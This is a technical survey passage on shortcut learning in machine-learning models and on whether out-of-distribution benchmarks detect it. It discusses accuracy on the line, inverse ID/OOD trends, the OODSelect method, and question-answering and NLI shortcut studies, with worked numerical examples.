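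Larger models did not give consistently more stable results. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the normalised deviation on HANS rose from 10.95 for the base version of BERT to 18.47 for the large version, and from 6.60 to 10.67 for XLNet, another pretrained language model, but fell from 15.42 to 10.27 for RoBERTa.

Longer training also didn't always reduce reliance on the heuristic. *Lexical Generalization Improves* reports a few settings, including one with a large model called ELECTRA, where reliance was lower earlier in fine-tuning than at the end. Accuracy on the development set was not much lower at that earlier stage, so keeping the highest-scoring checkpoint would have gained little accuracy and left a model that relied more on the heuristic.

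## When do models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on shifted data?

The 100 BERT models had such similar in-distribution scores that the scores could predict almost nothing, but these scores can predict a great deal when models range from poor to excellent. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data and on shifted data, then plotted its OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy.

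Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with

$$z=\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Moving from 50% to 60% adds 0.25, while moving from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

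On this scale the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
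| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source usually moved it along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy, but not off it. The lines lay below the diagonal, so models were less accurate on shifted data, but the drop was predictable from their in-distribution accuracy.

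This pattern, accuracy on the line, looks like evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. If models relied to different degrees on a shortcut that raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy, the points should scatter or slope downwards. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked for such a trade-off across many datasets and reported none. Miller and colleagues wrote more cautiously that better ID accuracy reliably improved OOD accuracy on the shifts they studied, but left open whether raising ID accuracy was the best way to improve OOD accuracy.

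They also offered a simple mathematical model of the pattern. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, normally distributed around $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. On the shifted data these become

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma,$$

where $\Delta$ is a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on $\Delta$,

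$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}),$$

with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy scores about 81.5% on the shifted data, and one with 95% scores about 87.5%.

The result assumes that every useful feature weakens in the same proportion and that the rest of the change is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. A correlation reversal breaks both assumptions because it affects a shortcut feature that the models use. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses $\Delta$.

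Some datasets in the same study did not fit the pattern. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced $R^2$ to 0.44, but $R^2$ was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The largest exception was Camelyon17, in which models detect tumour tissue on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

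### Inverse patterns in real data

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also uses Camelyon17 as its main example. Teney and colleagues started with ten versions of a network that the dataset's creators had pretrained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, with ten further seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. In nearly every group that shared a pretrained network, models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

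These models covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy, so Teney and colleagues widened it by training 24 last layers at a time with an extra penalty. If $g_i$ is the $i$-th classifier and $h$ its input, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{h}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to the input would most increase the classifier's top score. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have similar gradients, so the product of those gradients is large, and the penalty pushes the classifiers towards different features. In the resulting plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the models that did best on held-out data were not the best for the new hospital.

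Teney and colleagues think earlier studies missed such patterns because of how they chose their models. When they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and put all ten pretrained networks on one plot, the downward slopes disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy. Many studies discard any model whose ID accuracy is below the best available, which removes the models that would reveal a trade-off. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of *Spawrious*, which reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy among models that all scored 98–99% in-distribution. Selecting models for high ID accuracy also favoured the most colour-dependent models in Colored MNIST.

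Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. In one, a small BERT model sorted the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects, and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. Another was Waterbirds, where the OOD score was worst-group accuracy. An inverse pattern is less surprising there because the worst group usually consists of birds on the wrong background. Teney and colleagues also found an inverse pattern in results from Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) on three NLI benchmarks with severe shifts, but a positive pattern in the same researchers' question-answering tests, which had milder shifts.

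The Camelyon17 results show that trade-offs occur, but not how common or how large they are. Some of the slopes are visible only on enlarged plots, and the clearest ones come from linear classifiers trained with an unusual penalty. The trade-off is also specific to a particular way of training, not inherent in the task. Other methods, which build in knowledge about tissue slides, beat both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiment.

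Wrong labels in the training data can also cause models with higher in-distribution accuracy to do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, studied models that fit noisy training data closely. To reproduce a wrong label, a model has to use some peculiarity of the example, so it gives small weights to many features that have nothing to do with the task. These weights may do little harm on in-distribution data. Suppose a model has 1,000 such weights, each 0.005 in size. If the features stay near zero, they barely affect the model's output, but a shift that moves each feature one unit in the harmful direction changes the output by 5.

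Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers in this situation, and found that higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy in both synthetic and real datasets. More data of the same quality did not fix the problem and could make it worse, since a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to fit. This matters for NLI, where annotators' mistakes account for many of the hard-to-learn examples.

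### When does a shift penalise a shortcut?

A model can rely on a shortcut and lose no accuracy on shifted data if the shortcut still works there. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that shortcuts still work on most popular out-of-distribution benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not penalise the shortcuts it is supposed to test. This would explain why models trained in the ordinary way often score higher on these benchmarks than those trained with methods designed to avoid shortcuts.

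Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) states that, for a test to be useful, the shortcut's correlation with the label must either reverse on the new data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on such images but may miss the condition in untreated patients.

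A simplified version with two features makes the condition exact. Let the core feature (signs of collapse in the lung) and the shortcut (signs of a tube) each have an average of $+1$ for sick patients and $-1$ for healthy ones, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. On the shifted data the shortcut's averages become $+a$ and $-a$. The model adds the core feature to $w$ times the shortcut and answers "sick" if the total is positive. Its accuracies on the probit scale are

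$$z_{\text{ID}}=\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}},\qquad z_{\text{OOD}}=\frac{1+aw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}.$$

| Weight on shortcut, $w$ | ID accuracy | OOD, slightly weaker ($a=0.8$) | OOD, much weaker ($a=0.2$) | OOD, reversed ($a=-0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 80.2% | 63.8% |

The model with the highest ID accuracy gives the two features equal weight. It does better on the shifted data than a model that ignores the shortcut when $a$ is above $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. Below that value it does worse, even if the correlation has weakened without reversing. In the column for $a=0.8$, the three models show accuracy on the line, although two of them rely on the tube.

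When $a$ is positive, increasing a model's weight $w$ on the shortcut from 0 to 1 steadily raises its ID accuracy, but its OOD accuracy rises only until $w=a$ and then falls. Teney and colleagues found the same pattern on Camelyon17, though they did not identify which features caused it.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift meets the condition, so a benchmark that shows it is a poor test of shortcuts. Actual collections of models can complicate this inference, because models also differ in how well they detect the core feature. Suppose a weak network extracts a core signal of strength 0.5 and a strong one a signal of 1.5, and the shortcut carries no information on the shifted data ($a=0$):

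| Network | Weight on shortcut | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Weak | 1 | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| Strong | 0 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Strong | 1 | 96.1% | 85.6% |

For both networks, using the shortcut raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Yet the two accuracies have a correlation of $+0.72$ on the probit scale across all four models. Pooling models from different networks in this way could also hide the trade-offs that Teney and colleagues found when they looked at each pretrained network separately.

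If all the models gave the shortcut a weight of 1, every model would satisfy $z_{\text{OOD}}=z_{\text{ID}}-0.71$, however well it detected the core feature, and the correlation would be perfect. A tight line can therefore mean either that the shortcut does no harm or that the models all rely on it to about the same extent. In the second case, the harm shifts the line below the diagonal.

Miller and colleagues found some evidence of such a shared loss. They tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. These models' results fell on a different line, closer to the diagonal, which suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop. Part of the gap remained, so the new test images are probably also somewhat harder for these models.

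### Which benchmarks meet the condition?

On Colored MNIST, models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on shifted data when the test set is the environment with reversed colours. This result depends as much on the split as on the dataset. When Salaudeen and Koyejo added another environment in which colour agreed with the label about 70% of the time, in the usual direction, models still did far worse on the reversed environment than on the others. When they instead added one with a reversed correlation, accuracy became similar across environments, much as it did when Li and colleagues rotated the environments.

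Most widely used benchmarks fail the accuracy-on-the-line criterion, because models with higher ID accuracy also tend to have higher OOD accuracy on them. ImageNet-V2 and the new CIFAR-10 test sets clearly fail, with $R^2$ above 0.99. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures by which several more fail, including PACS, Terra Incognita and VLCS. In PACS, models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, and the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is 0.81. The correlation is 0.89 for Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from cameras at different sites, and 0.95 for VLCS, which combines four collections of everyday photographs.

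Waterbirds is an example if researchers use worst-group accuracy, since Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern between that measure and in-distribution accuracy. The evidence on Camelyon17 is mixed. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear trend, Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns within groups of related models, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two hospitals. The results evidently depend on which models and which hospital a study includes.

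The same is true of CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that models label as toxic or not. Stanford HAI reports that the audit found spurious correlations to be a concern in this dataset, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 on their version of the test. A shortcut may therefore do harm on some groups of comments even when the overall correlation is strong.

### Searching for the examples that better models get wrong

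To look for such groups, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect. It picks out OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. An invented case with three models and eight examples shows how these can exist inside a test set with the opposite trend:

| Model | ID accuracy | Correct on examples 1–6 | Correct on examples 7–8 | OOD accuracy on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
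| A | 80% | 2 | 2 | 50.0% |
| B | 85% | 4 | 1 | 62.5% |
| C | 90% | 6 | 0 | 75.0% |

The model with the highest in-distribution accuracy is also the most accurate across all eight shifted examples. However, it gets the last two wrong, while the model with the lowest in-distribution accuracy gets them both right.

OODSelect works as follows:

1. Researchers train a large and varied collection of models on the same ID data. The number ranged from 710 for CivilComments to 4,200 for VLCS, and the image models ranged from AlexNet, a network from 2012, to vision transformers.
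2. They measure each model's ID accuracy on held-out data and convert it to the probit scale.
3. They record every model's result on every OOD example in a table $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets example $j$ right and 0 otherwise.
4. They choose a subset size $S$ and give each example a selection weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Model $i$'s accuracy on the selected examples is $\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j/\sum_j s_j$.
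5. An optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\,s}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples. The second term keeps the size of the selection close to $S$. Allowing weights between 0 and 1 makes the search practical, because it is impossible to try every subset of 100,000 images.

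For the chest X-rays, 1,800 models learned from four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormal finding. The OOD test set was a fifth collection, from a single institution. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was about 0.86 on all 71,433 test images, but $-0.60$ on a subset of 55,000. In Terra Incognita, it was 0.89 on all 6,122 photographs and $-0.77$ on a subset of 1,000.

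Since 77% of the X-rays show the inverse trend, the positive trend must come from the remaining 23%. If one model is 2 points more accurate than another on the whole test set but 1 point less accurate on the 77%, it must be about 12 points more accurate on the other 23%.

### Would a search like this always succeed?

Searching thousands of examples for a subset that gives a negative correlation might turn one up by chance. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore split the models into three groups. They used 60% of the models to select the examples, 20% to choose among versions of the selection, and the last 20% to measure the correlation. A subset that reflected only chance patterns in the first group would not give a negative correlation on new models.

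They also compared the selected subsets with random ones and with the examples misclassified by the most models. The table shows correlations from their detailed results, where the value for 55,000 X-rays is $-0.46$, while their main plot shows $-0.60$. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

| Test data | All examples | Selected subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset | Most-misclassified subset of equal size |
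|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0.80 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 30,000 (23%) | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0.83 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
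| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Random subsets of these sizes had correlations close to those of the full test sets. The search can fail, as it did on PACS. With 250 sketches, it found at best a weak negative correlation, and the rank correlation was positive. With 750 sketches, even the ordinary correlation was about zero.

The results for X-rays and CivilComments are strong by either measure, but those for Terra Incognita and hospital 5 are much weaker. The rank correlation is only $-0.22$ on the 1,000 wildlife photographs and has the opposite sign at hospital 5, so a minority of unusual models must account for much of the headline correlation. On a larger subset of 1,500 wildlife photographs, the two measures agree more closely, at $-0.40$ and $-0.54$.

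Models of similar design might also share quirks, so the held-out models might not be a fully independent check. The researchers repeated the X-ray experiment with whole architecture families kept apart. For example, ResNets helped select the images but did not appear in the final test. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear, so part of the effect is specific to particular designs and part is common to models trained on these data.

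Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used the most-misclassified examples as a comparison to test whether OODSelect just collects difficult or mislabelled images. A mislabelled image can produce an inverse trend by itself, because a better model is more likely to give the true answer and so be marked wrong. The researchers found that accuracy on the most-misclassified examples usually had a near-zero correlation with in-distribution accuracy, and concluded that OODSelect was finding something other than difficult or mislabelled images.

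This control is weaker for the smaller subsets. In small subsets the correlation is often exactly zero, probably because nearly every model gets every example wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. In somewhat larger subsets it is sometimes clearly negative, reaching $-0.44$ on X-rays and $-0.51$ at hospital 5. Difficulty or wrong labels may therefore explain part of the inverse pattern in some smaller subsets, but they are a poor explanation for the largest ones, where the most-misclassified examples have a strongly positive correlation.

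Opposite trends could also appear without any shortcut, because models that answer "no finding" more readily would do better on healthy patients and worse on sick ones. But 39% of the selected X-rays were labeled "no finding", compared with 38% of the full test set, so the search had not simply separated the two labels.

It is less clear what the selected images have in common. The X-ray subset had more patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs (68% against 61%). It also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices. In Terra Incognita, the photographs left out tended to resemble the training data, with centred animals in daylight, while the selected ones included partly hidden animals and infrared images. These differences are compatible with shortcuts such as daylight, but nobody changed the lighting of a photograph to see whether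 the models' predictions changed. OODSelect identifies images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, and reliance on a particular feature is one possible cause.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested several vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and can classify pictures without training on the task. On the selected subsets, these models' accuracy rose with their accuracy on the ID data, with correlations of 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. If wrong labels caused the inverse pattern, vision-language models with higher ID accuracy should also have done worse on these subsets. The positive correlations are some evidence that the pattern instead comes from what the other models learned in training on the ID data.

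These results are not good evidence that vision-language models avoid shortcuts. The models were not trained specifically on either the in-distribution or the out-of-distribution data. Either both were new to the models, or their training data had included both, since many of the datasets are public. Either way, the comparison doesn't test how a model trained on one source performs on another.

### Is a correlation that helps on average spurious?

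One response to these results, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, is that a feature that improves accuracy on the OOD data as a whole is a useful feature. Any imperfect feature fails on some examples, and a doctor who relies on a symptom that is right for most patients has not made a mistake just because it misleads in some cases.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that overall accuracy is too narrow a standard. For instance, an association between occupation and gender may exist in both the training and test data because it exists in society. A model that uses this association can score well on both and still treat people badly if they don't fit it.

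The two sides disagree mainly about what the model is for, so both can accept the measurements. If a hospital must choose one model, the one with higher ID accuracy will probably make fewer mistakes overall when the hospital's patients resemble the full X-ray test set, but it tends to be the worse choice when they resemble the selected 50,000. Identifying these patients would also help the hospital improve the model for them, as MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* points out.

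## Do different test sets agree about which models rely on heuristics?

Salaudeen and colleagues found that models can rank in opposite orders on different groups of examples within a single test set. Rankings can also differ between whole test sets, which is a problem for anyone who chooses a model by its OOD score to avoid shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, examined this practice in extractive question answering, where a model answers by picking out a phrase from a passage. They ranked ten models by accuracy on six test sets and by reliance on known shortcuts, then compared the rankings.

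### Measuring reliance by a drop in accuracy

Their measure adapts one from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023). The original measure sorts existing questions by whether a shortcut can solve them, so it needs no new test data. One shortcut is to choose a phrase close to words from the question. For every question in the validation set of SQuAD, a large question-answering dataset, Mikula and colleagues counted the words between the correct answer and the nearest question word in the passage. The answer was more than seven words away for 1,651 of the 10,570 questions, and models did worse on these.

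If $a_{\text{with}}$ is accuracy on the questions that the shortcut can solve and $a_{\text{without}}$ is accuracy on the rest, the relative drop is

$$d=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{a_{\text{with}}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 90% of the first group right and 81% of the second. Its relative drop is $9/90$, or 10%.

The published figures are calculated more conservatively. Mikula and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and kept the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies. They compared the bottom of the better group's range with the top of the worse group's. In the invented case, these bounds are about 87.9% and 83.7%, which gives a relative drop of 4.8% instead of 10%. Mikula and colleagues reported the gap in percentage points, while Štefánik and colleagues reported it as a relative drop.

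Neither version strictly measures reliance, because the two groups contain different questions and one group may be harder for any reader. To check this, Mikula and colleagues scored SQuAD's human annotators against each other. For one shortcut, answer length, people also did considerably worse on the group with longer answers, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer begins and ends. Most models showed about the same gap as people on that split.

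### Ten models and six test sets

Štefánik and colleagues tested four shortcuts besides distance from question words. A model may expect the answer to contain words from the question, to match the question's rarer keywords, to have a typical length, or to include the first named entity of the right type, such as a person for a "who" question. Five of the ten models were among the thirty most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face. All ten had trained on SQuAD, so SQuAD's validation set measures ID accuracy and the other five sets measure OOD accuracy.

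To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

with a small correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Ten models form 45 pairs. TriviaQA accuracy and low reliance on shortcuts put 40 of them in the same order and 4 in the opposite order, with one tie, so $\tau$ is 0.81. For NaturalQuestions the counts are 24 and 20, and $\tau$ is 0.09.

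| Test set | $\tau$ with average reliance | $\tau$ with reliance on question-word distance | $\tau$ with reliance on answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

(Štefánik and colleagues give both 0.81 and 0.87 for TriviaQA. The ranks they publish for the ten models produce 0.81.)

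ID testing therefore matched the reliance ranking much better than two of the five OOD sets did. For two unrelated rankings of ten models, $\tau$ would fall between about −0.49 and 0.49 in 95% of cases, so the results for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are compatible with no relationship.

The advantage of TriviaQA over ID testing is much less certain. TriviaQA puts four pairs of models in the opposite order, compared with six for ID testing. This advantage disappears among the six models that rely least on shortcuts, which is the group someone would normally choose from. For those six, the published ranks give a $\tau$ of 0.64 for SQuAD and 0.55 for TriviaQA.

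T5-large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. Štefánik and colleagues write that choosing a model by these test sets can result in one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model. Their detailed results suggest about 29%, since the average relative drop is 4.65% for T5-large and 3.61% for the least reliant model, a version of ELECTRA.

Most of that difference comes from answer length, where T5-large drops by 15.0% and ELECTRA by 11.0%. On question-word distance, T5-large has the smallest drop of all ten models. T5-large generates its answers, while the other models select a phrase from the passage. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. T5-large may therefore make more mistakes in long answers, so the extra 23% or 29% is weak evidence that it depends more on shortcuts.

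### Accuracy as a common cause

SQuAD's validation questions contain the same shortcuts as its training questions, in about the same proportions. If a test set could reveal reliance only by breaking a shortcut, SQuAD should have been the worst of the six. Its $\tau$ of 0.70 is probably due to models with more or better pretraining tending both to answer more questions correctly and to rely less on shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues found this general pattern when comparing several pretrained models. The two measures also use the same questions, so a model that fails on questions a shortcut can't solve has both lower ID accuracy and a larger relative drop.

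The same common cause could produce much of the correlation for TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA, so a high $\tau$ doesn't show that a test set detects shortcuts in particular. Testing that would require comparing models with equal ID accuracy.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, applied a control of this kind in NLI. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other NLI datasets. They removed all neutral pairs, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

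| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS (pairs with rearranged words) | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 differ by two points on held-out SNLI data, but OPT is 16 points better on SciTail and OLMo2 is 22 points better on WNLI. A researcher who used only SciTail or only WNLI could reach opposite conclusions about which model generalises better, depending on the test.

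Boglioni and colleagues then compared checkpoints within each family and size. For each OOD set, they fitted a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its ID accuracy, and computed the residual, which is the actual score minus the predicted score. If the curve predicts 60% on HANS and the checkpoint scores 64%, the residual is +4 points. The partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation between their residuals. It is positive if checkpoints that do better than predicted on one set also tend to do so on the other.

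Boglioni and colleagues found that residuals on tests that penalise heuristics didn't consistently rise and fall together, as we would expect if a single tendency to use those heuristics caused the unexpected successes and failures. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations didn't become consistently stronger with model size.

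In the 2021 NLI study, WNLI was the only OOD set that could properly test for a flip. Even if the model had behaved differently on WNLI for reasons related to word overlap, we could infer little from the result about how it or another model would behave on SciTail or HANS.

### Shortcuts shared between question-answering datasets

Štefánik and colleagues propose that some OOD tests fail because they contain the same shortcuts as the training data and so don't penalise them. To look for shared shortcuts, they trained RoBERTa-large on each of the six datasets in turn and measured its relative drop on SQuAD's validation questions:

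| Training data | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22% |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

(These averages are comparable with each other but not with the earlier ones, where RoBERTa-large trained on SQuAD has an average of 3.93%.)

Models that had never trained on SQuAD still did worse on the questions that SQuAD's shortcuts can't solve. The drop was about five times as large after training on TriviaQA or SearchQA as after training on SQuAD. Part of this difference may arise because the drop is a percentage of the model's accuracy, which is lower without SQuAD training. A gap of 4 points is a 4.4% drop from 90% but an 8% drop from 50%. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mikula and colleagues measured the gap in points and still found that every one of SQuAD's shortcuts mattered more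 after training on TriviaQA.

Mikula and colleagues tried three methods for removing shortcuts from a BERT model trained on SQuAD, targeting one shortcut at a time. Resampling, which repeats questions from the rarer group until both groups are equally common, reduced the accuracy gap for every shortcut but lowered OOD scores by 0.45 points on average. Confidence regularisation discourages the model from being confident on questions that a shortcut can solve. When they applied it to question-word distance, OOD scores rose by 2.8 points on average and by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions, but the gap it was meant to close grew by 1.1 points.

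An improvement on OOD data is therefore poor evidence that a method has removed a shortcut. The third method, which trains the model alongside a deliberately biased one, reduced the gaps most on average but lowered OOD scores by 5.3 points. It also tended to lower ID accuracy, so the OOD scores may have fallen partly because the model got worse overall.

Shared shortcuts don't explain which test sets matched the reliance ranking. TriviaQA matched it best, although models trained on TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much as models trained on SQuAD did. NaturalQuestions matched it worst, but models trained on NaturalQuestions relied on the shortcuts about as much as models trained on SQuAD did. Only the SearchQA result fits the explanation.

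Štefánik and colleagues suggest that format may be responsible. SearchQA passages have markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions passages contain references within the text. A model could lose accuracy on these datasets because it handles unfamiliar formatting badly, and the ranking would then mostly reflect how well models handle formatting. The same shortcut can also be easier to learn from one dataset than from another. Shinoda and colleagues found such differences between SQuAD and NaturalQuestions for matching words and for matching the type of answer a question asks for.

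AdversarialQA is the most encouraging case. Its annotators wrote questions meant to make a model trained on SQuAD fail. Mikula and colleagues found that training on AdversarialQA reduced reliance on every shortcut for which the SQuAD model had a larger gap than people did. AdversarialQA was also one of the better test sets in the later study. A dataset built to target a known model's weaknesses may be more useful than one that only comes from a different source.

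These results cover one task and only some of the ways a model can fail. Štefánik and colleagues started with seven known shortcuts but could use only five, because the other two made no significant difference for most of the models. Nine of the ten models are encoders, which read the passage and mark where the answer starts and ends, and all ten are small by current standards. The ranking gives each shortcut equal weight. The drops range from 4.1% to 11.6% for question-word distance but only from 0.06% to 1.53% for shared words, so a difference of a few tenths of a point can move a model several places.

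### A shortcut that survives in some image tests

Image classification has a clearer example of a shortcut that helps on some OOD tests and hurts on others. Any image is a sum of wave-like patterns of different widths and directions, known as its frequencies. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. The search keeps 60% of the remaining frequency patches at each of six stages, which leaves $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the spectrum. These frequencies mostly correspond to textures.

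They then removed everything else from the test images. If a network still recognised more than a chosen share of a class's images, they counted that class as having a shortcut. For "window screen", a standard network called ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete images and 94% of the filtered ones, so what they removed had been lowering its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues compared accuracy on classes with and without a shortcut:

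| Test images | Texture | Classes with a shortcut, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | Kept | More accurate |
| Photographs with blur, noise or weather effects (ImageNet-C) | Largely kept | More accurate |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | Mostly lost | About equally accurate |
| Cartoons, paintings and toys (ImageNet-R) | Lost or changed | Less accurate |

Models recognise classes with a shortcut more accurately than other classes in photographs, but less accurately in cartoons and paintings. The loss of texture explains this reversal better than the possibility that these classes are easier to recognise, which could explain only their higher accuracy on photographs. However, nobody varied the texture alone in these renditions.

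The choice of test set also affects comparisons between networks. CCT, which combines convolutions with a transformer, had shortcuts in more classes than the other three networks in the study. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 80.6%, close to ResNet-50's 80.1%, but on the corrupted photographs CCT scored 57.7% and ResNet-50 scored 48.9%. A researcher who used the corrupted photographs to check for shortcuts would have preferred CCT, even though it had more of them. CCT had also learned other features that help to identify the classes, so its higher score may be deserved, but the test doesn't measure texture reliance.

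### Do benchmarks agree about the best method?

Even benchmarks built to test methods for avoiding shortcuts can rank those methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 training methods. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and negatively with those on NICO++, another image dataset. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

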